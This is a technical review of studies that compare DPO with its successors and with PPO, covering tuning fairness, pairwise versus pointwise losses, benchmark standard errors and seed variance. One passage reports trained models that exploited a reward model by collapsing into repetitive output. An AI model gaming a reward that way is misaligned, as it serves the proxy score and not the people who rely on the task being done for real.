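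The most obvious explanation for the rise is that the original DPO baseline was poorly tuned. The best β for DPO was 0.005, and Meng and colleagues had noted that a smaller β can help this model on AlpacaEval 2. However, each group trained its own SFT model and chose its own sampling settings, so tuning may not explain the whole rise.

One large difference between pairwise methods remained on Mistral. On Arena-Hard, SimPO came first with 22.3%, while IPO scored 15.9%, and their intervals don't overlap. SimPO had a larger search, with eight values of β to IPO's six and an additional sweep over seven values of γ, but the extra runs seem unlikely to explain a 6.4-point gap.

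### Pairwise against pointwise

Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that the choice between a pairwise and a pointwise loss matters more than anything else they compared. They used a permutation test to check whether the pattern in the Llama scores could be a coincidence. There are 70 ways to split the eight methods into two groups of four. For each split, the test computes the difference between the two groups' average scores. The p-value is the share of the 70 splits that give a difference at least as large as the one between the pairwise and pointwise methods.

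For the 8B model, the pairwise methods' average LC win rate is 5.13 points above the pointwise methods' average. The pairwise methods hold the top four places, so no other grouping gives as large a difference, and the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. This is the lowest value the test can produce, so a larger gap would not have lowered it. It is also little evidence that a gap matters in practice. For the 3B model, the pairwise lead on Arena-Hard is only 1.4 points, but p is again 0.014 because the pairwise methods again hold the top four places. The 3B lead on LC win rate is 0.49 points, which four of the 70 groupings match or exceed, so p = 0.057.

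These p-values overstate the evidence somewhat. The first version of the paper had already described the pattern in the same scores, so the test did not check a new prediction. The benchmark scores also come from the same trained models, so the repeated values of 0.014 are not independent confirmations. The Mistral experiment is more convincing because it came afterward, and the two groups' scores again did not overlap on LC win rate, raw win rate or Arena-Hard.

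The four pointwise methods might still each be weak for some unrelated reason. Comparing methods that use the same score but different losses helps rule that out. ORPO and ASFT both use the log-odds, yet they finished first and last on LC with the 8B model, 7.4 points apart. The choice of score seems to matter much less, since IPO, which uses the log-ratio, was almost level with ORPO.

Gorbatovski and colleagues extended this check to math by training Qwen 2.5 models on about 53,000 preference pairs and measuring the share of correct final answers on six test sets. These tests don't use a judge, so judge bias toward long answers can't affect the results. Besides the log-odds, they used scores from two other variants, AlphaPO and a forward-KL version of DPO, each in both a pairwise and a pointwise loss. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

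| Score | 7B, pairwise | 7B, pointwise | 14B, pairwise | 14B, pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds (ORPO, ASFT) | 29.7 | 29.0 | 32.8 | 30.8 |
| AlphaPO | 29.5 | 29.2 | 31.6 | 29.2 |
| Forward KL | 26.7 | 26.4 | 28.4 | 27.5 |

The pairwise loss scored higher in all six comparisons, by less than a point at 7B and by 0.9 to 2.4 points at 14B. Among the eight main methods, pairwise and pointwise scores overlapped at 7B, where SimPO, a pairwise method, scored below two of the pointwise methods. At 14B, the pairwise methods scored 31.5% to 32.8% and the pointwise methods 30.8% to 31.0%.

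DPO also scored higher on math than SimPO, its best-known successor. DPO reached 30.2% at 7B and 32.8% at 14B, about 1.3 points above SimPO at each size, and no other method clearly beat it. At 7B, SimPO's search covered up to 264 combinations of settings, compared with 24 for DPO. However, SimPO's best β was 20, the highest value tried, so the search may have stopped before reaching its best settings.

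### Settings chosen on the test benchmark

Gorbatovski and colleagues used the AlpacaEval 2 LC win rate to choose the learning rate for each β, and they reported the best LC score from each method's Llama search. Each reported score therefore partly reflects luck in the selected run.

That makes the absolute scores too high, but it can't explain the gap between the two groups. Suppose that all of a method's settings were equally good and chance alone moved each score by about 0.8 points. In the idealized model from the previous section, the best of 7 runs would be too high by 1.1 points and the best of 36 runs by 1.7. The smallest and largest searches would therefore differ by only 0.6 points through luck, while the gap between the groups is 5.1. The pointwise methods also scored lower despite having more chances to get a lucky run, with 112 runs at 8B compared with 67 for the pairwise methods.

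The ranking within the pairwise group is much less certain. Gorbatovski and colleagues also report the average of each method's three best runs at 8B. IPO leads on this measure with 27.1%, followed by SimPO with 27.0%, DPO with 26.2% and ORPO with 25.7%. ORPO drops from first place to fourth because its best run was almost 4 points above the average of its next two. All four averages are well above the best pointwise average, 22.8%.

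Other benchmarks provide a partial check. The paper lists a single best configuration for each method and model, so the Arena-Hard scores appear to come from models chosen on AlpacaEval 2, with no further selection. Among the 8B models, the pairwise methods held the top four places on both Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations judged here by Kimi K2.5. The 3B models showed no such pattern on MT-Bench.

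The limits of the learning-rate grid are a more serious concern than selection. In the 8B search, DPO and IPO did best at the highest learning rate tried for them, and APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO did best at the lowest, so better rates may lie outside the grid. With a wider search, DPO might score above 26.8%, which would shrink the variants' small leads. Three of the four pointwise methods might also improve, which would narrow the gap between the groups. The 7.4-point difference between ORPO and ASFT doesn't have this weakness, because both did best at rates well inside their ranges.

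The ranking also depends on the model that preference training starts from. Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated the 8B experiment with SFT models trained on 1% to 100% of UltraChat. With 10% of the data, the methods reached at least 95% of their full-data scores. With less than 5%, DPO and IPO did best, and at 3% ASFT beat both ORPO and SimPO. The researchers reused the settings they tuned for the full SFT model, so some methods may have scored lower because those settings no longer suited them.

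### Why a pairwise loss might do better

In the first version of their paper, Gorbatovski and colleagues argued that well-tuned methods should perform similarly. As β approaches zero, the factor σ(−z) in DPO's gradient approaches 0.5 for every pair, and they claimed that the gradients of IPO, SimPO, NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero then point in the same direction as DPO's. For SimPO, this holds only when the two answers are equally long, because SimPO normalizes by length. DPO's best β at 8B was 0.003. At that value, even a gap of 50 between the log-ratios leaves the factor at 0.46, so DPO may well have trained near this limit. But the argument also covers pointwise methods, which should then have done as well as DPO. They did worse, and the final version of the paper omits the argument.

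The final version focuses on the gap instead, and explains it using what Gorbatovski and colleagues call prompt-specific bias, the average score a model gives to all the answers to one prompt. This average varies between prompts, but it doesn't affect which answer to a prompt ranks higher, so it doesn't matter for a model that only has to rank answers.

A pairwise loss doesn't change when both answers' scores rise by the same amount. In the running example, the chosen and rejected answers have average log-probabilities of −1.5 and −1.4 per token, which give log-odds of −1.25 and −1.12. With β = 1, ORPO's loss is 0.76 and ASFT's is 1.78. If both log-odds rise by 1, ORPO's loss stays at 0.76, because it depends only on the difference between them. ASFT's loss falls to 1.46, even though the ranking is just as wrong as before.

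The general proof is short. A pairwise loss has the form $\phi(r_w-r_l)$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the two scores. Its derivative is $\phi'$ with respect to the chosen answer's score and $-\phi'$ with respect to the rejected answer's, so the two add up to zero and the loss has no slope in the direction that shifts both scores together. For ASFT with β = 1, the derivatives are $p_w-1$ and $p_l$, or −0.78 and 0.25 in the example. Training therefore raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's, but the upward push is stronger. The derivatives add up to −0.53 instead of zero, so the loss also favors a higher average of the two scores. (Cal-DPO doesn't fit neatly into either group, since its loss contains a pairwise term, but at the small values of β that worked best its pointwise terms dominate.)

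They hypothesize that a pointwise method uses part of the model's capacity to change these averages, and that this matters most for tasks of medium difficulty. On an easy task, the model has enough capacity for both jobs. On a very hard task, it lacks the capacity to remove the bias, so both kinds of loss do about equally well. They place 3B summarization at the easy end, 3B chat at the hard end, and the 8B and Mistral chat experiments in between.

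They tested the idea on artificial data. Each of the 2,000 examples had one number for the prompt and one for the quality of each of two answers. In the biased version, they added 0.9 to both answers' values for about half of the prompts, which left the better answer unchanged. They then trained tiny networks with one to eight hidden units to score the answers, and averaged 1,000 runs per configuration. Without the bias, pairwise and pointwise losses were equally accurate at every size. With it, the results overlapped at one hidden unit, the pairwise losses were more accurate at three, and all methods were equally accurate again above four. The pointwise losses also removed more of the bias, which is consistent with the hypothesis.

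For the real models, the bias was measured with the intraclass correlation, which is high when a prompt's two answers tend to get similar scores and −1 when their scores always cancel out. At 8B, the correlation was higher for the pairwise methods, which suggests that the pointwise methods had removed more of the bias. At 3B, the results were mixed in both chat and summarization.

The experiment with tiny networks shows that the proposed mechanism can produce a gap like the one at 8B. The evidence that it produced the gap in the language models is weaker. Models trained with pointwise methods had less bias and lower scores, but nobody has shown that removing the bias lowered the scores. Gorbatovski and colleagues leave open whether removing it is good or bad.

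The explanation has also changed to fit the results. In the first version, Gorbatovski and colleagues tested only networks with one and three hidden units. Pairwise losses reached 44% accuracy against 42% for pointwise losses at one unit, and 89% against 71% at three, so they suggested that larger models benefit more from pairwise losses. Under the later account, the advantage should disappear again once a model is large enough for its task. They have no measure of difficulty apart from the results, so a stricter test would be to train much larger models on the same chat data and see whether the gap closes. Their only experiment above 8B was in math, where the gap grew from 7B to 14B.

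## Do other re-comparisons agree?

The near-tie between SimPO and DPO on Mistral came from one research group's pipeline. Other groups have compared DPO with its successors on different models and tasks, mostly using scoring methods other than AlpacaEval 2. Some searched hyperparameters more thoroughly than others, and their rankings differ.

### DPO and SimPO on safety prompts

Ahrabian and colleagues used about 86,000 GPU-hours for their comparison, 5.5 times as many as Gorbatovski and colleagues. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium with DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, the length-normalized version of DPO. The preference pairs came from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and the test prompts came from HH-RLHF, a different dataset about helpful and harmless answers. They chose mismatched datasets because a publicly released model also receives prompts unlike those it was trained on. A reward model from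 the OpenAssistant project scored each answer.

The table compares the best run of each method. Ahrabian and colleagues report the LN-DPO and SimPO results as percentage changes from DPO. The table shows these results converted back to the original units.

| Best run | DPO | LN-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 119.8 | 100.8 | 92.4 |
| Departure from the SFT model (KL divergence) | 55.0 | 40.7 | 43.6 |
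| Scores above the dataset's chosen answer (%) | 77.1 | 77.7 | 79.5 |
| Scores above the SFT model's answer (%) | 60.7 | 62.0 | 63.7 |

DPO's average reward score was 1.6, and LN-DPO's was almost the same. SimPO's was 2.7% higher than DPO's, a lead of about 0.04 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that lead means a rater has a 51% chance of preferring the SimPO answer. The prompt-by-prompt results are similar, with SimPO scoring higher on 51.1% of prompts and DPO on 47.5%. SimPO's tuning grid also had almost five times as many combinations as DPO's, which could account for such a small lead.

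The difference in length is much larger. SimPO's answers were 22.9% shorter than DPO's and scored at least as well. LN-DPO, which keeps the reference model, got about 70% of that reduction, so most of the shortening probably comes from length normalization rather than from dropping the reference model.

LN-DPO and SimPO are closer relatives than their names suggest. Expanding LN-DPO's log-ratios gives SimPO's loss with a different margin for each pair:

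$$\gamma_{w,l}=\beta\left(\frac{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}\right)$$

In the running example, the reference model gives the chosen answer an average log-probability of −1.56 per token and the rejected answer −1.36. With β = 2, LN-DPO's margin is therefore −0.41, whereas SimPO uses a margin of 1 for every pair in that example. The factor σ(−z), which scales the gradient, is 0.45 for LN-DPO and 0.77 for SimPO. LN-DPO's factor is smaller because the reference model gives the rejected answer a higher average log-probability than the chosen one. The smaller gradient limits the damage if the label is wrong, but it also means the model learns less if the label is right and the pair is one it most needs to learn from. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that LN-DPO may overfit less and tolerate wrong labels better, but they didn't test this.

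Ahrabian and colleagues also compared the methods at less than ideal settings, using each method's 75th-percentile run by score. DPO beat SimPO on 44.3% of prompts, down from 47.5% when both were at their best. They call DPO's decline sharp and recommend SimPO as a starting point, with γ near 1.2.

How far DPO falls at the 75th percentile depends partly on how many bad settings its grid contains. Ahrabian and colleagues widened each range until the scores leveled off or became extremely variable, and many DPO runs learned almost nothing beyond the SFT model. Suppose the two largest of DPO's five β values, 0.3 and 0.5, produced its worst 40% of runs. Without those runs, the new 75th-percentile run would be the one that was originally at the 85th percentile. They recommend a β of 0.05 for DPO, and a user who starts there avoids much of the bad region. DPO may still be harder to tune than SimPO,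 since its scores also varied more at small values of β.

Two choices in the scoring limit what can be concluded from these results. Generation stopped at 256 tokens, which cut off very long answers. DPO's answers were longer and probably hit this limit more often, which would understate the difference in length and might also lower DPO's score. The reward model was also small and older, chosen to keep scoring so many runs manageable. Ahrabian and colleagues acknowledge that better ones had since appeared. Another reward model might easily reverse a lead of 0.04 points.

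### The same budget for every algorithm

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, compared DPO, IPO and KTO with more than a dozen other algorithms, many of them forms of reinforcement learning. They did not test SimPO or ORPO. The abstract mentions seventeen algorithms, but the table of win rates lists eighteen. The two tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and writing helpful and harmless dialogue. For each task, every algorithm started from a 2-billion-parameter model built on Google's Gemma and trained for that task. The researchers also ran the summarization task with a rules-based reward instead of a reward model.

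Spangher and colleagues tuned three hyperparameters for each algorithm and tried three values of each, for 27 combinations. For every algorithm, two of the three were the learning rate and the weight of the penalty for deviating from the SFT model. The third was specific to the algorithm, and they chose it after consulting the algorithms' inventors. This protects against a common problem in re-comparisons, where researchers tune unfamiliar methods over the wrong settings.

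The published details don't quite match this design. Eighteen algorithms with 27 combinations on three tasks would need 1,458 runs, but Spangher and colleagues report more than 3,500 without explaining the difference. Some of their best settings use a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, which is not one of the three rates in the stated grid. They also report that DPO's best β for summarization was 0. In the standard DPO loss, a β of 0 makes the loss constant at ln 2, so the model learns nothing. β must therefore do something else in their implementation, so other researchers can't simply copy these settings.

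A 7-billion-parameter Gemma judge compared each trained model with the SFT model on 200 prompts. The table shows some of the win rates, in percent.

| Algorithm | Summarization | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| KTO | 57 | 59 |
| DRO (direct reward optimization) | 61 | 58 |
| GPO (general preference optimization) | 64 | 49 |
| GRPO (group relative policy optimization) | 75 | 68 |
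| REINFORCE with baseline | 69 | 69 |

GRPO and REINFORCE are reinforcement learning algorithms. DRO learns from single scored answers, and GPO is a family of pairwise losses that includes DPO and IPO. Spangher and colleagues put DPO and IPO in the top group. DPO belongs there on both tasks, but IPO's dialogue model was no better than the SFT model it started from.

IPO's poor result might come from how they picked runs. They first filtered the runs by reward and by ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference text. They warn that some models earned high rewards by collapsing into repetitive output, such as one that kept repeating a fragment of a word. A run that exploits the reward model like this can pass the filter and then lose to the SFT model under a different judge. IPO's selected dialogue run used a learning rate ten times DPO's, which might have made this failure more likely,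 but the published results don't show whether it happened.

The judge was only 70% accurate. If its mistakes were random and equally likely in both directions, a model that truly wins a share $w$ of comparisons would have a measured win rate of

$$0.7w+0.3(1-w)=0.3+0.4w$$

Random mistakes thus pull every score toward 50% and make differences look smaller. If all the judge's mistakes were random, KTO's 57% on summarization would correspond to a true rate of about 68%, and DPO's 69% to about 98%. But then no measured rate could exceed 70% except by luck in the choice of prompts, and GRPO scored 75%. Some of the mistakes were therefore probably systematic, such as a preference for a certain style, and these can favor one algorithm over another. Spangher and colleagues do not report answer lengths, so length could be part of that preference.

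Spangher and colleagues also used an online form of DPO, which collects new preferences during training, whereas the original version learns from a fixed dataset. They don't describe IPO or KTO as online. If those two learned from a fixed dataset, DPO's lead over them would partly reflect fresher data rather than a better loss. DPO's high rank is therefore weaker evidence about the original offline version.

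### Opposite rankings on math problems

Two studies compared DPO with its variants on the GSM8K math problems, which need no judge, and they reached opposite conclusions about KTO.

*PORT* (Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid, 2024) trained Falcon2 11B to write the next step of a solution. The chosen answer was a correct step from the GSM8K training set, and the rejected answer was the same step with only its digits replaced by random ones. For example, "48/2 = 24" might become "32/4 = 19". The two answers therefore have the same number of characters, so the training pairs are unlikely to teach the model to prefer longer or shorter answers.

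In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B on the UltraFeedback chat data. They started each method from an SFT model, from the pretrained model and from a finished instruction-tuned model. The table shows GSM8K scores in percent, with the first row from Lahlou and colleagues and the others from Saeidi and colleagues.

| Starting point | SFT | DPO | IPO | KTO | ORPO | CPO |
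|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon2 11B, after SFT | 55.43 | 58.91 | 56.40 | 54.59 | 55.42 | – |
| Mistral 7B, after SFT | 26.76 | 30.62 | 31.31 | 34.72 | – | 27.89 |
| Mistral 7B, pretrained | – | 36.01 | 19.86 | 42.15 | – | 34.19 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 37.68 | 33.58 | 38.05 | 38.28 | – | 38.51 |

Lahlou and colleagues conclude that DPO's variants do not improve on it, "even with extensive hyperparameter tuning for each method separately". The model trained with DPO solved 777 of the 1,319 test problems, compared with 744 for IPO and 720 for KTO. However, the tuning was less equal than the quotation implies. Lahlou and colleagues tuned the optimizer, learning rate, number of epochs and β for DPO, but only β for IPO and KTO, which kept DPO's learning rate and single epoch. Ethayarajh and colleagues had found that KTO needs a higher learning rate than DPO, so using DPO's rate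 may explain part of KTO's lower score.

ORPO's search covered six weights for its penalty and three learning rates. The best combination used the smallest weight and the smallest learning rate, $10^{-8}$, which is 800 times lower than DPO's. The model hardly changes at that rate. ORPO scored 55.42%, almost exactly the SFT model's 55.43%, and both scores correspond to 731 solved problems, so no setting in the search improved on the SFT model. The matching scores also suggest that ORPO started from the SFT model. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that ORPO does badly when it starts from an SFT model and its loss keeps the SFT term.

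Lahlou and colleagues also chose the settings by accuracy on the GSM8K test set, which slightly inflates the best scores, especially for the most heavily tuned method. In a later experiment, they report 58.30% for what seems to be the same DPO setup, which means it solved eight fewer problems than in the main comparison. DPO would still lead IPO by 1.9 points at that score.

Saeidi and colleagues didn't tune any of the methods, and used a β of 0.1, a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ and one epoch throughout. KTO beat DPO on GSM8K by 4.1 to 6.1 points, depending on the starting point, and they conclude that KTO consistently outperforms the other methods. But a β of 0.1 is 20 times the best value that Gorbatovski and colleagues later found for DPO with the same base model and preference dataset. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned for chat, and math may favor a different β, but we can't tell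 how well DPO can perform from a single setting.

Some of the evidence for KTO also disappears when the tables are checked. Saeidi and colleagues report averages of 68.83% for KTO and 65.64% for DPO on seven reasoning benchmarks after SFT. DPO's seven scores actually average 68.29%, which cuts KTO's lead from 3.2 points to 0.5. The 65.64% figure matches DPO's question-answering average in another table, so it looks like a copying error. They also state that KTO did best on MT-Bench with the instruction-tuned model, but their table shows IPO at 7.60 out of 10 and KTO tied with DPO at 7.51. KTO does have an advantage in math in their runs, but its claimed general advantage is much weaker.

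Lahlou and colleagues nevertheless cite *Insights into Alignment* as confirmation that DPO outperforms its variants, which is the opposite of its conclusion.

### How far the results line up

The evidence on SimPO is consistent but comes from few studies. Of the re-comparisons here, only Ahrabian and colleagues tested it, and they found that it had a negligible lead over DPO at the best settings. Gorbatovski and colleagues similarly found a near-tie on Mistral. The two groups used different models, data and scoring methods, so the same flaw is unlikely to explain both results. Neither found that SimPO was worse than DPO overall, and Ahrabian and colleagues found it easier to tune.

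Studies disagree on whether KTO beats DPO. DPO led by 10 and 12 points on the two tasks in Spangher and colleagues' table, and by 4.3 points in Lahlou and colleagues' study. KTO led from all three starting points when Saeidi and colleagues fixed the settings. A poorly chosen β for DPO could produce this pattern, but the first two studies also didn't give KTO an equal chance, because DPO had fresh data in the first and more tuning in the second. The type of training data may matter too, since chat preferences can teach a model to lay out a solution more clearly, while corrupted digits mainly teach it to avoid wrong numbers.

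IPO's results vary more. It tied with DPO on summarization and trailed by 18 points on dialogue. On GSM8K, it ranged from 16 points behind DPO to 4.5 points ahead. These results fit poorly with the 8B Llama experiments of Gorbatovski and colleagues, where careful tuning put IPO slightly ahead of DPO. IPO may depend more on its settings or training data than the other methods, although no study here measured that directly.

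Other comparisons only partly support the gap that Gorbatovski and colleagues found between pairwise and pointwise losses. In summarization, the pairwise methods DPO, IPO and GPO all beat the pointwise methods KTO and DRO. In dialogue, DPO still beat KTO and DRO, but IPO and GPO trailed them by 7 to 10 points. KTO came last on Falcon2, which fits the gap, but the order that Saeidi and colleagues report on Mistral contradicts it.

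### DPO against a tuned PPO

DPO was once the new method that beat an older baseline, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO was the usual algorithm for the reinforcement learning step of RLHF, and it limits how much the language model can change in one update. By 2024, methods without a reward model, such as DPO, often had the best results on academic benchmarks, even though developers had used reward models to train ChatGPT and Claude. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, asked whether PPO had done badly because researchers weren't using it well.

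Xu and colleagues identified three changes that matter for PPO. The first is to normalize the advantages, which measure how much better an answer turned out than expected, so that their scale stays steady from batch to batch. The second is to use large batches. The third is to update the reference model slowly, as a moving average of the model being trained, which gives the trained model more room to improve. They report that PPO with these changes beat DPO in every experiment, from dialogue to programming. On CodeContest, a set of competitive programming problems, their PPO model raised the best result from 16.4% to 22.4%. The earlier result came from AlphaCode, DeepMind's 41-billion-parameter system, so the six-point gain doesn't measure PPO's lead over DPO.

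Xu and colleagues also argue that DPO has a weakness that tuning can't fully remove. In theory, every solution that PPO can reach also minimizes DPO's loss, but so do some solutions that PPO would avoid. As an invented example, suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.4 each and C a probability of 0.2, and the dataset contains one pair, in which A beats B.

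| Model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| First trained model | 0.79 | 0.0079 | 0.2021 |
| Second trained model | 0.04 | 0.0004 | 0.9596 |

Both trained models make A 100 times as likely as B, so they have the same DPO loss for any β. But the second model almost always answers C, which raters never compared with another answer. PPO generates answers during training, so it would soon produce C, and the reward model would score it. A low score would make C less likely, but the score may also be wrong if C is unlike the answers in the reward model's training data. In practice, DPO starts from the reference model and may never drift as far from it as the second model does.

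It is also unclear whether Xu and colleagues put equal effort into both methods. In their conference slides, they list "How can we make PPO work?" among their questions. Researchers who set out to make a baseline work can easily give it more attention than its rival, just as inventors can favor a new method.

PPO's lead looks smaller in later work. Ahrabian and colleagues summarize the findings of Xu and colleagues and of *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison et al., 2024). They put PPO's advantage at about 1% across benchmarks when PPO and DPO learn from the same data, and at about 10% when PPO has a "gold" reward model. On this reading, most of PPO's potential advantage comes from better information about which answers are good, and little comes from the algorithm.

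In contrast, Spangher and colleagues found that DPO did better than PPO, with a win rate of 69% on both summarization and dialogue, compared with PPO's 58% and 59%. They used online DPO, so it shared PPO's advantage of learning from new answers. They tried 27 combinations of settings for each method, but PPO's search varied only the learning rate, penalty weight and sampling temperature, and didn't test any of the three changes that Xu and colleagues had recommended. Unless their implementation already included those changes, the search would not have found PPO's best performance.

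## How large must a gain be to stand out from noise?

Many of the leads in these comparisons are between 1 and 3 points. A lead that small might disappear if the researchers used different prompts or trained both models again. Adding prompts reduces only the error from the choice of prompts, so researchers also need to repeat the training to reduce the error from variation between training runs.

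### Error from a limited set of prompts

AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts stand in for everything users might ask, and another 805 would give a somewhat different win rate. The standard error (SE) estimates how different. For a score averaged over $n$ prompts, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives

$$SE=\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(s)/n}$$

where $s$ is the score on a single prompt. About 95% of the time, the measured average falls within 1.96 standard errors of the score that an unlimited supply of prompts would give.

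Gorbatovski and colleagues report these errors for their comparison of single-stage and two-stage training. On LC win rate, the error was 0.85 points for DPO and 0.84 for the two-stage version of ORPO. The errors on the raw win rates were larger, at about 1.2 points. If the two scores' errors are independent, their variances add:

$$SE_{A-B}=\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2}=\sqrt{0.84^2+0.85^2}\approx 1.2$$

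Multiplying by 1.96 gives a threshold of about 2.3 points for the difference between two LC scores and about 3.3 points for raw win rates. ORPO's LC lead of 0.7 points and DPO's raw lead of 2.2 points in the same experiment are both well below these thresholds.

Checking whether two scores' 95% intervals overlap is a stricter test than this one. Each LC score has an interval of about ±1.65 points, so the intervals overlap unless the scores differ by more than about 3.3 points. A lead of 3 points would be statistically significant even though the intervals overlap.

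SimPO's original LC leads over DPO range from 3.8 to 6.4 points. If their errors were similar, all of them exceed the 2.3-point threshold, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain them. R-DPO's best lead over DPO is 2.3 points, right at the threshold. In the later 8B experiment by Gorbatovski and colleagues, the four pairwise methods' LC win rates were too close to tell apart, but DPO's 3.6-point lead over the best pointwise method exceeds the threshold.

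Published standard errors can be wrong. For Mistral 7B, Gorbatovski and colleagues list LC standard errors of only 0.06 to 0.15 points, although the raw ones are still about 1.2 and the benchmark has the same 805 prompts. If the LC figures were right, IPO's 1.5-point lead over SimPO would be more than 12 standard errors from zero. With errors of 0.8 points, as in the Llama experiments, it would be only about 1.3 standard errors from zero.

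The way LC scores are calculated may be responsible. According to *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), the LC win rate is a prediction from a fitted regression, not a plain average of the judge's decisions. The regression may remove some real noise, but a standard error based only on the spread of its predictions would omit the uncertainty in the regression itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing (2026) that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If that applied here, the LC threshold would rise from 2.3 points to between 3.9 and 5.9.

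### Comparing two models prompt by prompt

The two models answered the same prompts, and a prompt that suits one model often suits the other. The 2.3-point threshold does not account for this correlation, which researchers can use to reduce the error if they have the results for each prompt.

In an invented example, a variant wins on 185 of the 805 prompts (23%) and DPO wins on 161 (20%), so the variant leads by 24 prompts. This lead depends only on the prompts that exactly one model wins, and its standard error, in prompts, is roughly the square root of their number.

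| | Both win | Only the variant wins | Only DPO wins | Neither wins | Lead, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins mostly on the same prompts | 121 | 64 | 40 | 580 | 2.4 |
| Wins on unrelated prompts | 37 | 148 | 124 | 496 | 1.5 |

The same 3-point lead is significant in the first case and not in the second. Miller's general formula for a paired comparison subtracts the part of the variation that the models share:

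$$SE_{A-B}=\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2-2\rho\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual prompts. With ρ = 0.5, the threshold falls to about 1.7 points for LC win rates and 2.3 for raw win rates. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found across a very large number of model pairs that the paired error of a difference is usually close to one model's own error, as it is when ρ = 0.5 and both models have equal errors. This finding comes largely from tasks with right and wrong answers, so it may not hold for win rates. Two models trained from the same SFT model could well have a higher ρ, which would lower the threshold further.

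Pairing LC scores takes more work because they come from a regression. One way is to resample the 805 prompts with replacement, refit the regression for both models, record the difference in their scores, and repeat the process many times. A reader can't do this from a table of final scores.

Some of the error comes from the model's random sampling, since it might answer the same question well on one attempt and poorly on the next. Wang found that this usually contributes more to the paired error than the choice of questions does, so averaging several answers to each question greatly reduces the error. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing and averaging together cut the difference needed for significance from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

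If a variant's true lead were exactly at the 1.7-point threshold, chance would push the measured lead below it about half the time. Statistical power is the probability that an experiment detects a real difference of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80% power, which requires a true difference of 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.96. For LC win rates, that is about 3.3 points without pairing and 2.4 with it. Detecting a 1-point gain with 80% power would take roughly 4,500 prompts even with pairing.

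### Randomness in training

Testing on more prompts gives a more precise comparison of two particular models, but people choosing between DPO and a variant want to know which method would do better if they trained again. A new training run with the same settings but a different seed produces a different model, because the seed usually determines the order of the training data and the starting values of any newly added weights.

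Changing the training seed can shift a score by more than the benchmark's own error. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek, and the same configuration scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% with three different seeds. They had spent weeks interpreting differences between training recipes that were all smaller than this 7.7-point range. One bad run caused nearly all of the range, so a researcher who trains each method once could mistake an occasional failure for a property of the method. Seeds also matter outside math and reasoning. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model had a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 after fine-tuning, depending on the seed.

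Those experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and DPO results may vary less between seeds. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compared five training sequences with three seeds each and found that DPO generally reduced sensitivity to the seed. Researchers have to measure this variation for each model and benchmark.

If each method has $n$ runs and the scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of σ, the two sources of error combine as

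$$SE_{A-B}^2=SE_{\text{prompts}}^2+\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}$$

Suppose researchers train each method once and compare paired LC scores, with a prompt error of 0.85 points. If σ is 1 point, the threshold rises from 1.7 to 3.2 points, and all four of SimPO's original leads over DPO still exceed it. If σ is 2 points, the threshold is 5.8 points and only the largest lead exceeds it, although four leads in the same direction are stronger evidence than any one alone.

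Researchers can also pair runs by seed. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports five seeds for a model trained first with SFT and then with DPO, and calculates DPO's gain within each seed. The variation in the gain across seeds was much smaller than the gain itself, so a single lucky run can't explain it. Pairing could also help compare two preference losses when their runs start from the same model and train on the data in the same order, to the extent that a given seed helps or hurts both.

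### Twenty methods with five seeds each

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) repeated training on a larger scale, running DPO and 19 other methods five times each. All 100 runs started from the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers to GSM8K's 7,473 training problems, and the score is the percentage of the 1,319 test problems answered correctly. The table shows some of the results.

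| Method | Mean (%) | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.62 | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.36 | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.48 | 2.11 | +0.71 | 0.62 |
| Hinge | 49.87 | 2.43 | +0.11 | 0.94 |
| DPO | 49.76 | 2.27 | – | – |
| AlphaPO | 41.68 | 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.23 | 2.12 | −11.54 | < 0.0001 |

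The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good. ORPO and DPOP beat DPO at the usual threshold of 0.05, but Li made 19 comparisons. If every method were equally good and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. Li applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, giving 0.05/19 = 0.0026. Only SimPO has a p-value below this, and it is worse than DPO. Li concludes that none of the variants significantly outperforms DPO, and compares this with the earlier finding about GAN losses.

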